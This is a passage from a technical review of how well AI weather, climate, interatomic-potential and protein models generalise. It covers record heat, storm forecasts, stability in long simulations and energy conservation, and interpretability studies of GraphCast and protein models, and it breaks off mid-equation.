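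Error that rises in a straight line with temperature does not by itself prove that a model's forecasts are capped. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and a model always predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If its forecasts account for 90% of the variance in temperature, they will average 9 °C above normal for days that turn out 10 °C above normal, and 13.5 °C above normal for days that turn out 15 °C above. The shortfall grows from 1 °C to 1.5 °C without any cap. A hard cap would produce a much steeper line, because each extra degree of heat above the cap would add a full degree of error.

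But averaging should matter most at long range, where the outcome is most uncertain, and the AI models trailed HRES by the widest margin at short range. GraphCast's result for 2020 is also hard to attribute entirely to unfamiliar weather. The version used for those forecasts had trained on data up to 2019, so some of the "records" may not have exceeded what was in its training data. Translocation evidently did not close the gap with HRES, even though a temperature that breaks a record in one place is often ordinary in another.

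### Ensembles and record heat

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object to the comparison with HRES because a deterministic AI model estimates the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one of them. An average varies less than the outcomes, so even a perfect model of this type would predict too few records.

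This explains the missing records better than it explains the errors in intensity. If HRES were a random draw from the possible outcomes, it would contain no more information about the actual outcome than the average does. It would fall short of the observed records by just as much on average, with random error added. HRES must therefore have had another advantage. It may have benefited from its finer grid, or from being scored against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts and with which it shares much local detail. Zhang and colleagues also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for operational use against that analysis, and HRES was still more accurate, but those models use a coarser grid.

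Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested GenCast and FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model that combines four networks and varies each one randomly to produce different forecasts. Both predicted record heat over land in 2022 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, the mean squared error of the probabilities they gave for a record was lower than the ECMWF ensemble's, by 24% for FGN and 21% for GenCast. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN.

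Simple, repeated errors caused much of the physics-based ensemble's poor performance on records. A statistical correction based on its forecasts from 2018 and 2019 reduced the share of completely missed records to between 9% and 16%, about the same as FGN's. But it improved the probabilities by only 14%, so the AI models kept a real advantage.

These results depend partly on what counts as a record. ERA5 contained 622,799 record values in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the models against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble did better on some measures. The AI models again did better when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and FGN's probabilities three days ahead were 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

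Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to struggle with records too, because they learn from the same history. Even if the models do have this limit, in the newer results they forecast record heat at least as well as the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues do not claim that the models can extrapolate, and translocation could account for much of the models' success, since these records are also local.

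### Typhoons with unusual paths

Weather can also be unusual in pattern without being especially strong. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted 104 storms in the north-western Pacific by path. They compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based model, starting both from ECMWF's analysis.

| Path | Storms | Pangu-Weather's average position error, relative to ECMWF's model |
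|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

Pangu-Weather did worse on sudden turns, as one might expect of a model that relies on typical patterns. But it did best on loops, which were even rarer, so rarity alone cannot explain its performance. Xu and colleagues blame the model's blurred picture of a storm's core, which they say matters most when the surrounding winds steer the storm weakly. Yet they also report that Pangu-Weather tended to do better than ECMWF's model under weak steering, the opposite of what their explanation implies. The unusual groups contained only 14 and seven storms, so chance may have played a part.

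Relying on typical patterns can also produce a correct forecast of an exceptional event. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. In a study described by Messori and colleagues, researchers found that AI models predicted the front's timing and location three to four days ahead more accurately than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. The researchers suspect that the AI models had simply learned how fast such fronts usually move. The AI models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across the front.

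### Right places, weak winds

Probabilistic AI models have greatly improved forecasts of the paths of tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared 15-day forecasts from two such models, FGN and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for storms in 2025. They turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and scored it by the probability it gave to the storm's actual position. FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast on 78%. The score uses only the ensemble members in which the storm appeared, but both AI models also produced the storms more often than the physics-based ensemble did.

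These storms were rare in that tropical cyclones cover little of the globe, but Chalumeau and colleagues did not select them for being stronger than any in the training data. A storm's path also depends largely on the surrounding winds, which are usually ordinary even around an extreme storm. FourCastNet predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about equally well whether or not its training data included strong storms. Accurately predicting a storm's path is therefore little evidence that a model has learned how hurricanes work.

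The relationship between wind and pressure is more informative. Stronger hurricanes have lower central pressure, and Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether the forecasts showed the same pattern. They ranked the storms' maximum winds and minimum pressures separately within each dataset, so that a general bias towards weak storms would not affect the result. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. FGN's training scores each variable at each place separately, so it does not directly reward getting this relationship right.

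However, the rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. If a model halved the wind at every pressure, its storms would violate the balance of forces in a hurricane, but the rank correlation would be the same. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the result does not show that the models learned a physical mechanism or that they predict the right wind for a given pressure.

Both models underestimated the strongest winds, especially in the first days of a forecast. Averaging is a less likely cause than it is for GraphCast, because these probabilistic models do not predict the average outcome. Their training data are a more likely cause. ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds of tropical cyclones, and the storms in both models were about as strong as ERA5's, even though the developers had fine-tuned the models on ECMWF's analysis, which has stronger winds.

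A model with better data on storm strength supports this explanation. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global analyses and a database of historical tropical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, intensity and size had an average advantage of at least a day over leading operational models. Its inputs were far coarser than those of regional hurricane models, so coarse inputs do not necessarily prevent accurate forecasts of a storm's strength. The network could have learned a statistical link between the large-scale weather and the winds at the core without simulating the core.

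None of these tests controlled which storms the probabilistic models had trained on. Retraining GenCast or FGN without Category 3 to 5 storms, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet, would show whether a probabilistic model can extrapolate to storms stronger than any it trained on. If it still predicted Category 5 storms, neither memorisation nor translocation could easily explain the result.

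Researchers can also simulate storms that have never occurred. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would make a weather model turn it towards the east coast of the United States. The real storm moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. When the model is a trained network, a search like this may find storms produced by the model's errors as easily as storms that could really happen. Running a physics-based model from the same altered conditions can help to tell them apart.

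## Surrogates put to work inside simulations

A ten-day forecast with GraphCast takes 40 steps. A ten-year simulation with the same six-hour step would take more than 14,000, and a simulation of moving molecules can take a million or more. Researchers use such long simulations to calculate quantities from the whole run, such as the average climate or the rate at which molecules diffuse through a liquid, and don't expect the individual states to match a record.

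A surrogate with a good test score can still give the wrong result in a simulation. Test inputs are all stored states from the training distribution, but in a simulation the model's output becomes its next input. Each error therefore moves the simulation further from the states in the training data, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. Shortcuts are especially risky because a model may rely on two quantities always occurring together in the stored data, and its own errors can break that relationship.

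### Weather models that run for years

In *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023) ran several weather models far beyond their intended range. FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather's 1-hour network eventually produced impossible values. Pangu-Weather's 6-hour and 24-hour networks did not, and their maps looked realistic at any given moment. But averaged over ten simulated years, Pangu-Weather's winds high above the equator were strong when they should have been close to zero.

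Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the instability to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn large features better than small ones. The small features are wrong from the first step, and the errors later spread to larger scales. These errors barely affect the usual accuracy scores at first because large features dominate the scores. A simple network trained on a two-layer model of the atmosphere failed in the same way, so the problem is not limited to complex designs. The explanation fits GraphCast less well because its small-scale errors stayed roughly constant, and the researchers suspect that something else made it unstable.

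Their remedy penalises small-scale errors during training, uses a more accurate time-stepping method, and keeps correcting the small scales during the run. With these changes, a network simulated the two-layer atmosphere for hundreds of years with a realistic average and variability. That is a much stricter test than a ten-day forecast, although it does not show how the network would respond if conditions changed.

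### Forces that do not conserve energy

Chemists use a similar surrogate to simulate atoms. A machine-learned interatomic potential takes the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and predicts their energy and the force on each atom. It is trained on slow quantum-mechanical calculations. A simulation program moves the atoms slightly according to these forces, calculates the new forces, and repeats.

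In nature, these forces are the downhill slope of an energy landscape. If $V$ is the energy and $\mathbf{r}_j$ the position of atom $j$, the force on that atom is

$$\mathbf{f}_j = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial \mathbf{r}_j}.$$

The forces on atoms are given by the slope of their potential energy $V$, so moving the atoms around any closed loop takes no net work. Otherwise they could gain energy from nothing by repeating the loop. A network can guarantee this by predicting only $V$ and computing the forces from its slope. Many recent models instead predict the forces directly, which makes them two to three times faster but doesn't guarantee that the forces match the slope of any energy.

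For example, suppose a weight on a spring can move in two directions, and the true force is $(-x, -y)$, which always points to the centre. A model predicts $(-x - 0.01y,\; -y + 0.01x)$. Its error is 1% of the force and always pushes anticlockwise. A weight circling in that direction gains about 6% in energy per round and has twice its original energy after 11 rounds. If the 1% error pointed towards the centre, the model would have the same test score, but the weight would only circle 0.5% too fast.

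Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measure this kind of error using the matrix $\mathbf{J}$, which records how each component of the force changes when each coordinate changes. If the forces come from an energy, this matrix is symmetric. The size of the asymmetric part relative to the whole,

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{J} - \mathbf{J}^\top \rVert}{2\,\lVert \mathbf{J} \rVert},$$

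is therefore zero. In the spring example it is 0.01. For four models that predict forces directly, it was between 0.004 and 0.032 in liquid water.

Bigi and colleagues then simulated water with two versions of the same network, one that computed forces from an energy and one that predicted them directly. The direct version's average force error on test data was about 30% higher. In simulations meant to keep total energy constant, the energy-based version kept the water near its starting temperature of 300 kelvin. With the direct version, the water heated up by about 7 degrees per trillionth of a second, so it would pass its boiling point after about ten trillionths of a second. With ORB-v2, a general-purpose model that had not trained on the same water data, the water heated up ten times faster than with the direct version.

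Simulation programs can remove excess heat with a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the direct version at the right temperature but slowed diffusion by a factor of about five. A thermostat acting on all the atoms together disturbed their motion less. It also kept the average temperature almost exactly right, but only because the oxygen atoms were 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold.

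The researchers trained one network to predict both direct and energy-based forces, and used the slower, energy-based forces to correct the simulation at every eighth step. The results were practically the same as with energy-based forces throughout, and the simulation took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone.

### Energy conservation is not enough

A model can conserve energy perfectly and still have the wrong energy landscape. Ananth and Yue (2026) proved in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that a model with tiny errors in energy and force can produce an almost entirely wrong distribution of simulated states.

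Their proof relies on the size of the space of possible atomic arrangements. A thousand atoms have 3,000 coordinates, and doubling the radius of a ball in 3,000 dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^{3000}$. The real system practically never visits most of this space because the energy there is too high. Test data therefore contain almost no examples from these regions, and a model's mistakes there barely affect its score. But if the model underestimates the energy in such a region, a simulation may spend nearly all its time there. The learned energy landscape can also contain a false valley that traps the simulation for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. This can happen even if the model fits every training example exactly and the simulation starts from one of them.

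Ananth and Yue constructed these landscapes to be as bad as possible, and stress that their theorems do not imply that any particular model fails. Stronger conditions, which limit the energy error everywhere, not just in typical arrangements, guarantee accurate sampling. Researchers cannot check these conditions for a large system, so they test individual properties instead. For this purpose, Chiang, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) built MLIP Arena, a benchmark that includes tests of chemical reactions and stability under extreme conditions.

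### Heat conduction as a test of the energy landscape

Thermal conductivity is a particularly sensitive test. In the crystals researchers usually test, atomic vibrations carry the heat. Each vibration's contribution depends on how much heat it holds, how fast it travels and how long it lasts. Its speed depends on the second derivatives of the energy, and its lifetime depends on both the second and third derivatives.

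Differentiation magnifies small errors that vary rapidly. Suppose the true energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ and a model adds a ripple, $0.001\sin(30x)$. The energy is wrong by at most 0.001 and the force by at most 0.03. But the second derivative, which should be 1, is wrong by up to 0.9, and the third, which should be 0, is wrong by up to 27.

Póta, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal conductivity predictions with foundation atomistic models*, used this sensitivity to compare five general-purpose models with quantum-mechanical calculations for 103 crystals. They calculated two errors for each crystal. If $\kappa$ is the total conductivity and $\mathcal{K}_i$ is the part of it that vibration $i$ contributes, these are

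$$\text{SRE} = \frac{2\,|\kappa_{\text{model}} - \kappa_{\text{ref}}|}{\kappa_{\text{model}} + \kappa_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{SRME} = \frac{2\sum_i |\mathcal{K}_{i,\text{model}} - \mathcal{K}_{i,\text{ref}}|}{\kappa_{\text{model}} + \kappa_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The SRE and SRME both range from 0 to 2. If two vibrations should contribute 6 and 4 to the total, and a model predicts 4 and 6, the total is right and the SRE is 0, but the SRME is 0.4. A low SRE with a high SRME therefore means the errors in the individual contributions cancelled out.

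The model MACE-MP-0 predicted the conductivity of beryllium telluride well because its errors cancelled, although the individual vibrations were visibly wrong. For beryllium oxide, its predicted conductivity was within 7%, and it also described the vibrations well. For lithium bromide, the errors did not cancel, and the predicted conductivity was off by a factor of about two.

The table shows average errors over all 103 crystals, along with each model's F1 score for identifying stable crystals, where 1 is perfect.

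| Model | F1 score for stability | Error in total conductivity (SRE) | Error in the vibrations' contributions (SRME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-v1 | 0.763 | 1.555 | 1.786 |
| SevenNet | 0.724 | 0.605 | 0.761 |
| MACE-MP-0 | 0.669 | 0.528 | 0.669 |
| CHGNet | 0.613 | 1.695 | 1.717 |
| M3GNet | 0.569 | 1.340 | 1.409 |

ORB-v1 was the best model at predicting stability and the worst at describing vibrations. Its direct prediction of forces probably contributed to the poor vibration results, but CHGNet, which computes forces from an energy, did almost as badly. The average errors also include the maximum error of 2 for every crystal that a model wrongly predicted to be unstable.

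Michele Simoncelli, one of the benchmark's creators, says in a Columbia University article that models sometimes give sensible predictions "for the wrong reasons" (Neff, 2026, *AI for Materials Needs to Be More Physics-Aware*). In the table, the two errors are fairly close for every model, so most of the mistakes in the vibrations also show up in the total conductivity. This suggests that sensible predictions for the wrong reasons are not the main problem on average. The larger problem was that developers had mostly compared models on energies and had not checked conductivity at all.

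Some of the errors were easy to fix. Póta and colleagues fine-tuned MACE-MP-0 on a single quantum-mechanical calculation for lithium bromide, with the atoms slightly displaced, and its error in predicting conductivity fell from 47% to 7%. Fine-tuning on three such calculations reduced the error to 2%, and the model's predictions then also agreed with laboratory measurements.

General-purpose models have also improved quickly since the benchmark joined Matbench Discovery, a public ranking of such models. *ILMlip* (2026) reports an SRME of 0.08 for the leading model. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) reports that the error falls steadily as models and training sets grow, so the earlier models' failures were not a fixed limit of the method. But a model that predicts stability well can still be much less accurate on conductivity. The largest ILMlip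 model reaches 97% of the leader's F1 score for stability, yet its conductivity error is 0.22, almost three times as high. Accuracy on conductivity doesn't guarantee accuracy on other properties either. Póta and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's errors in conductivity and its errors in the quantity that governs thermal expansion.

### Which constraints a model can learn

Some models do well without built-in physical rules. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and many networks are designed to guarantee that their predictions don't change either. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a large network called PET without that guarantee. Its error (SRME) was 0.119, compared with 0.125 to 0.218 for four leading models.

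They argue that some rules are easier to learn from data than others. They estimate that a network would need about 20,000 rotated copies of an atom's surroundings to learn that rotation makes no difference. This is feasible, especially since large datasets already contain similar arrangements in many orientations, but they know of no simple way to generate examples that teach energy conservation. PET's benchmark result therefore came from forces computed from an energy. Direct-force models with equally good test scores often did worse on derived properties, so the researchers recommend using direct forces mainly for early training or together with energy-based ones.

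Exact symmetry can even be a disadvantage. In one crystal form of titanium that is unstable at low temperature, the forces on the atoms cancel exactly, so a search for a stable structure would get stuck in that form if the model were perfectly symmetric. PET's slight asymmetry was enough to move the atoms into a stable arrangement. But studying the original form would require imposing the symmetry separately.

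### Rain and the humidity above it

Storm clouds are smaller than a climate model's grid cells, so the model approximates their effects with a parametrization. It estimates how much the clouds in a column of air heat and moisten that column, given its temperature and humidity. Several groups have trained neural networks to make this estimate.

In *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining* (2019), Brenowitz and Bretherton took a simulation of an ocean-covered planet, with grid cells 4 kilometres wide, averaged its results over cells 160 kilometres wide, and trained a network to predict the heating and moistening in each column of air. Their earlier network had done well on stored data, but simulations became unstable when its predictions fed back into the air's motion.

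They traced the problem to a strong correlation between rainfall and humidity in the upper atmosphere. Storms carry moisture upwards, so moist air at high altitude is largely a result of the storm below. But the network used this humidity to predict the rain and the heating that comes with it. This works well on stored data, just as wet streets are a good clue to recent rain.

In a simulation, such a clue can create a feedback loop. If the upper air is slightly too moist, the network predicts too much heating. The heated air rises and carries up more moisture, so the network predicts even more heating. If the error grew by 10% each round, it would be more than 100 times larger after 50 rounds. The stored data contain no such runaway cases because upper humidity never had this effect in the detailed simulation.

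Brenowitz and Bretherton removed the humidity and temperature of the upper levels from the network's inputs, so it could no longer rely on them. As *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019) describes, they also trained the network on several steps in a row, which penalised errors that build up. The simulations became stable, but their climate still drifted away from that of the original simulation. Choosing which inputs to remove required knowing the direction of causation, much as choosing the short memory that helped an orbit network find the force law required knowing the form of the law. Without those inputs, the network also couldn't account for any real influence that the upper levels have on storms.

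Researchers can detect some of these instabilities before running a full climate model. In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) combined a simplified version of each network with equations for waves in the atmosphere. The full simulation failed when this combination produced growing waves that travelled faster than 5 metres per second, but not when the growing waves stayed in place.

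### Climate trends in ACE2 and NeuralGCM

Newer models can simulate the whole atmosphere for decades without becoming unstable. ACE2 is a neural network that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, while NeuralGCM combines a neural network with a physics solver. Both were trained on ERA5 and receive observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs throughout a simulation.

In *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) ran NeuralGCM and ACE2 37 times each and compared their trends for 1981 to 2014 with those in ERA5. They counted a trend as correct if ERA5's value lay within the middle 90% of the runs. Both models reproduced the rapid warming of the Arctic and the warming high above the tropics, which physics-based models exaggerate. However, both underestimated the increase in extreme heat in the southwestern United States.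 NeuralGCM also missed the drying of the air there and in southern South America. ACE2 reproduced the South American drying and came closest to the drying trend in the Southwest, whereas physics-based models missed both.

These results are impressive for models trained only on short forecasts. ACE2 often did better than NeuralGCM, so including a physics solver does not guarantee better trends. NeuralGCM's solver even needed a correction to keep the average surface pressure from drifting.

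But both models received ocean temperatures as inputs, and these rose over the period, so the inputs already contained much of the trend being tested. All 34 years were also in NeuralGCM's training data. ACE2 trained on 19 of them, though its results were similar for the years it had not trained on. Matching past trends also doesn't show how the models would respond if only one influence changed. Carbon dioxide and sea temperatures rose together, so a model could reproduce the trend even if it attributed the effect of one to the other.

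### The right climate with the wrong response

Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, argues that a model can reproduce the average and variability of a climate without responding correctly to a disturbance. A simple case is a temperature anomaly $x$ that fades at the rate $a$ while random weather, of strength $\sigma$, keeps disturbing it:

$$dx = -a\,x\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

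In the long run, the anomaly has a variance of $\sigma^2/2a$. A model in which $a$ and $\sigma^2$ are both twice their true values has the same long-run variance and distribution of temperatures. But steady heating at the rate $f$ raises the average temperature by $f/a$ in the real system and by only half as much in the model.

Checking how quickly anomalies fade would reveal this error. Hidden variables cause a harder problem. Suppose a model learns only from the readings of a thermometer in a room. High readings usually last for hours because the room is warm. But if someone warms the bulb with a finger, the reading falls within minutes after they let go. The model would predict a slow decline, because the readings it learned from don't show whether the whole room is warm or only the bulb.

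Falasca studied a small simulated system with fast and slow variables. A network trained on a very long record of all the variables reproduced the system's statistics and its responses. With only some of the variables, success depended on which ones the researcher chose and how the model represented the rest. Leaving out the atmosphere's fast motions may therefore affect more than whether a model reproduces the butterfly effect.

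Instead of testing one disturbance after another, Falasca proposes giving one variable $x_j$ a brief push and measuring the average effect on each variable $x_k$ after a time $t$. If $R_{kj}(t)$ is this effect per unit of push, the response to any small disturbance $f_j(t)$ is

$$\delta\langle x_k(t)\rangle = \sum_j \int_0^t R_{kj}(\tau)\, f_j(t-\tau)\, d\tau.$$

A model that gets every $R_{kj}$ right will respond correctly to all small disturbances, though not necessarily to large ones. The same method can test the model's changes in variability, which may be wrong even when its average response is right.

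ACE2 has failed a test of this kind. In a study that Falasca describes, Van Loon and colleagues warmed the sea surface in one region of the model at a time and measured the change in the Earth's energy balance. This response matters for climate projections because the same amount of ocean warming can have different effects depending on where it occurs. ACE2 did not reproduce these effects quantitatively. Wu and colleagues later showed that researchers could overcome the problem in this case, but Falasca expects similar failures elsewhere, especially once emulators include an ocean that changes along with the atmosphere.

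Falasca suggests building smaller models for specific questions. One example represents sea surface temperatures by a few large-scale patterns and predicts how they vary together with the planet's energy balance. Random noise stands in for everything the model leaves out. The model largely reproduces the kind of variability seen in observations, including El Niño, and researchers can use it to estimate the effect of warming one region. Because it uses only large-scale patterns, it lacks the local detail that emulators such as ACE2 provide.

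## What the models' internals show

Most of the tests so far changed a model's input or training data and examined the output. Researchers can also study a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. This can show what information the network computes and at which stage, and sometimes whether the output depends on that information.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

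Researchers have used probes on protein models as well as on the orbit and Othello networks, to read a chosen quantity from a network's activity. In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the distances between amino acids after each of the 48 layers of OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2. The probes' R² rose from 0.50 at the start to 0.83 by layer 18, stayed almost level until layer 33, and then rose to 0.93. The target distances came from OpenFold's own final prediction, so the results show at which layers that prediction becomes readable but not how the network computes it.

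A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it, as the experiment with planets' energy showed. Even an untrained network carries a scrambled copy of its input from layer to layer, and a probe can often read a good deal from that copy.

A probe finds only what a researcher looks for. A sparse autoencoder instead splits activity into a long list of features without any instruction about what they should mean. In GraphCast, for example, the activity at each point of the internal mesh is a list of 512 numbers, $\mathbf{v}$. A typical autoencoder approximates it as

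$$\mathbf{v} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} \alpha_j \mathbf{w}_j,$$

where no more than 32 of the activations $\alpha_j$ may differ from zero. Each direction $\mathbf{w}_j$ is a feature. Researchers check where and when a feature is active and name it accordingly, so the name rests on a correlation.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Researchers remove a feature, strengthen it, or copy activity from the network's run on one input into its run on another, then run the rest of the network. If the output changes as the feature's name implies, the network probably uses the feature. Interventions need good controls because any large disturbance will change the output somehow. Later layers can also compensate for a change and hide its effect.

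### Storms inside GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained an autoencoder on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers. Two of the autoencoder's features tracked the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. They suggest that the network infers the ice, but acknowledge that they showed only a correlation. Sea ice depends closely on temperature and season, which GraphCast does receive. When they repeated the procedure with an untrained GraphCast, the features also had daily and seasonal rhythms, but looked much less like weather patterns.

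Another feature was active mainly at tropical cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened or weakened it by up to half at every step of a forecast for Hurricane Ida, and the predicted storm strengthened or weakened with it. The largest increase produced a runaway storm. With moderate changes, the wind and pressure stayed close to the balance of forces in a real hurricane, which FourCastNet's strongest storms had departed from. This does not prove that the feature represents a hurricane's physics because, as MacMillan and Ouellette point out, the rest of the network may have corrected the altered state.

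The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer with different random seeds. The best feature's score for overlap with real cyclones ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. A list of features is therefore underspecified in much the same way as the models themselves. In all five versions, information about a cyclone's position, strength and pressure pattern was spread over several features. In the deeper layers, the best feature for position matched the cyclone's location six hours later better than its current location. One would expect this of a network that is computing a forecast, but the researchers did not test whether GraphCast uses the feature.

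Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, intervened on two other features, one associated with convection and the other with rotating winds near the surface, in forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening storms. Resetting the convection feature to its usual level in calm weather reduced the predicted fall in pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same to the wind feature reduced it by a median of 3.0 hPa. Resetting control features changed it by less than 0.1 hPa, but they were barely active inside the storms, at about 2% of the level of the convection features, so resetting them was a small intervention.

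GraphCast tends to underestimate such storms. Gu and Last reduced its pressure error by a median of 51% by strengthening the convection feature, but only when they chose the best setting for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the setting using only the other six storms, the median error rose to 7.4 hPa, from 6.4 hPa without any intervention. In the same test, adjusting the rotation feature gave a median error of 2.5 hPa. Simply adding the average error from the other storms to the forecast gave 2.3 hPa, without changing anything inside the network.

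The same study found a feature that GraphCast relies on but has no meteorological meaning. It stays active at the same points of the model's internal mesh even when the researchers rotate the weather around the globe. Removing it increased the error in two-day forecasts of a standard pressure map by 19%, whereas removing a feature of similar extent had almost no effect. Gu and Last suggest that the model may exploit shortcuts that make sense only within its own design. But relying on such a feature is not in itself evidence of a wrong mechanism, because a conventional weather program also needs information about its grid, and some of GraphCast's mesh points have more long-range connections than others.

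In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) translated the activity after each layer of GraphCast and two other models back into weather maps. Large-scale winds were close to geostrophic balance at every layer, while smaller features came into balance only in the later layers. This resembles the adjustment that Hakim and Masanam observed in Pangu-Weather, but that adjustment took place over hours of simulated weather. A network's layers are stages in a calculation and need not follow the order of events in the atmosphere.

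### Stored motifs in a protein language model

ESM-2, the language model in ESMFold, has learned to fill in hidden amino acids. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) considered three explanations for its success. ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding, stored a description of each protein family, or stored pairs of short sequence motifs that tend to touch.

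The first test used 18 shortened proteins that lack part of a folded region. One was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, with two of its helices removed. ESMFold predicted that the remainder would keep its shape to within 0.81 Å, even though this would expose oily amino acids that the missing helices normally cover. AlphaFold 2 made the same prediction. Real fragments of this kind probably often unfold, so the result is evidence against a physical explanation of how the models predict structure.

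To find out which positions ESM-2 links, the researchers replaced each amino acid with every alternative and recorded how the model's predictions changed at all the other positions. For a protein of length $L$, this gives a table of $L \times 20 \times L \times 20$ numbers. Positions that strongly influence each other are likely to touch. Among the highest-ranked pairs that were far apart in the sequence, 80% were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard statistical model fitted to alignments. ESM-2 had evidently stored much of the information that other methods take from an alignment.

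The last experiment tested whether ESM-2 stores whole protein families or shorter motifs. The researchers hid a protein except for two touching segments of 11 amino acids each, then gradually uncovered more of the sequence. Uncovering the segments' immediate neighbours restored the predicted contact about three times as effectively as uncovering the same number of amino acids at random. The contact often appeared abruptly. In one bacterial protein, ESM-2 did not predict it with 13 neighbours uncovered on each side, but predicted it completely with 14. A lookup of stored motifs explains such a jump more easily than a calculation of physical forces does.

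Zhang and colleagues changed only the inputs, so they inferred the lookup from the model's behaviour rather than observing it inside the network. Their conclusion also applies only to ESM-2, not to the folding trunk, the part of ESMFold that turns ESM-2's output into a structure. Ovchinnikov, a co-author, had earlier argued that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy function. A network could do both, first looking up likely contacts and then using such a function to refine the structure. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that learning which amino acids are likely in a given context is not the same as inferring how sequences are related by evolution.

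Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, examined the folding trunk. A probe on ESM-2's final layer identified touching amino acids with an AUROC of only 0.64, which rose to 0.95 when the probe also received features from the trunk. The researchers conclude that the trunk computes the geometry. But Zhang and colleagues had extracted accurate contacts from an ESM-2 model of the same size. The model contained the contacts in a form that this probe did not detect, so a poor probe result does not show that information is missing.

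The researchers also traced how the trunk's features influence each other, and judged about 73% of the links to be consistent with known biochemistry. They rejected, for example, a link from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for bonds that only cysteine can form. A plausible link is weak evidence, because a biochemist could find a connection between many random pairs of features. When they intervened directly, removing a feature changed the linked feature only 1.42 times as much as a control change did.

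### AlphaInterp and the role of the alignment

AlphaFold 3 represents each pair of amino acids by 128 numbers. A part of the network called the Pairformer repeatedly refines these numbers, and another part then builds the structure from them. *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) recorded the numbers at four stages for 400 proteins published after the training cutoff. Probes predicted the distances between amino acids more accurately from the last stage than from the first, with R² rising from 0.31 to 0.47. Most of the predicted structures were accurate, so the numbers at the last stage must contain far more information about distances than these probes could extract.

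The researchers intervened by changing the pair activity after the Pairformer had finished. They measured the effect on the distance map, a side output that gives probabilities for 64 ranges of distance between each pair of amino acids. They used entropy, which can be at most $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$, to measure the map's uncertainty. Shifting the activity by one standard deviation along its main direction of variation raised the entropy by 0.009 on average. Copying the activity of an almost perfectly predicted protein into poorly predicted ones lowered the entropy by 0.268.

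Feldman and Skolnick interpret this as a transfer of certainty between unrelated proteins. But AlphaFold 3 computes the distance map directly from the pair activity. If $\mathbf{p}_{ij}$ is the activity for amino acids $i$ and $j$, the scores for the 64 ranges are

$$\mathbf{z}_{ij} = (\mathbf{p}_{ij} + \mathbf{p}_{ji})\,W + 2\mathbf{b},$$

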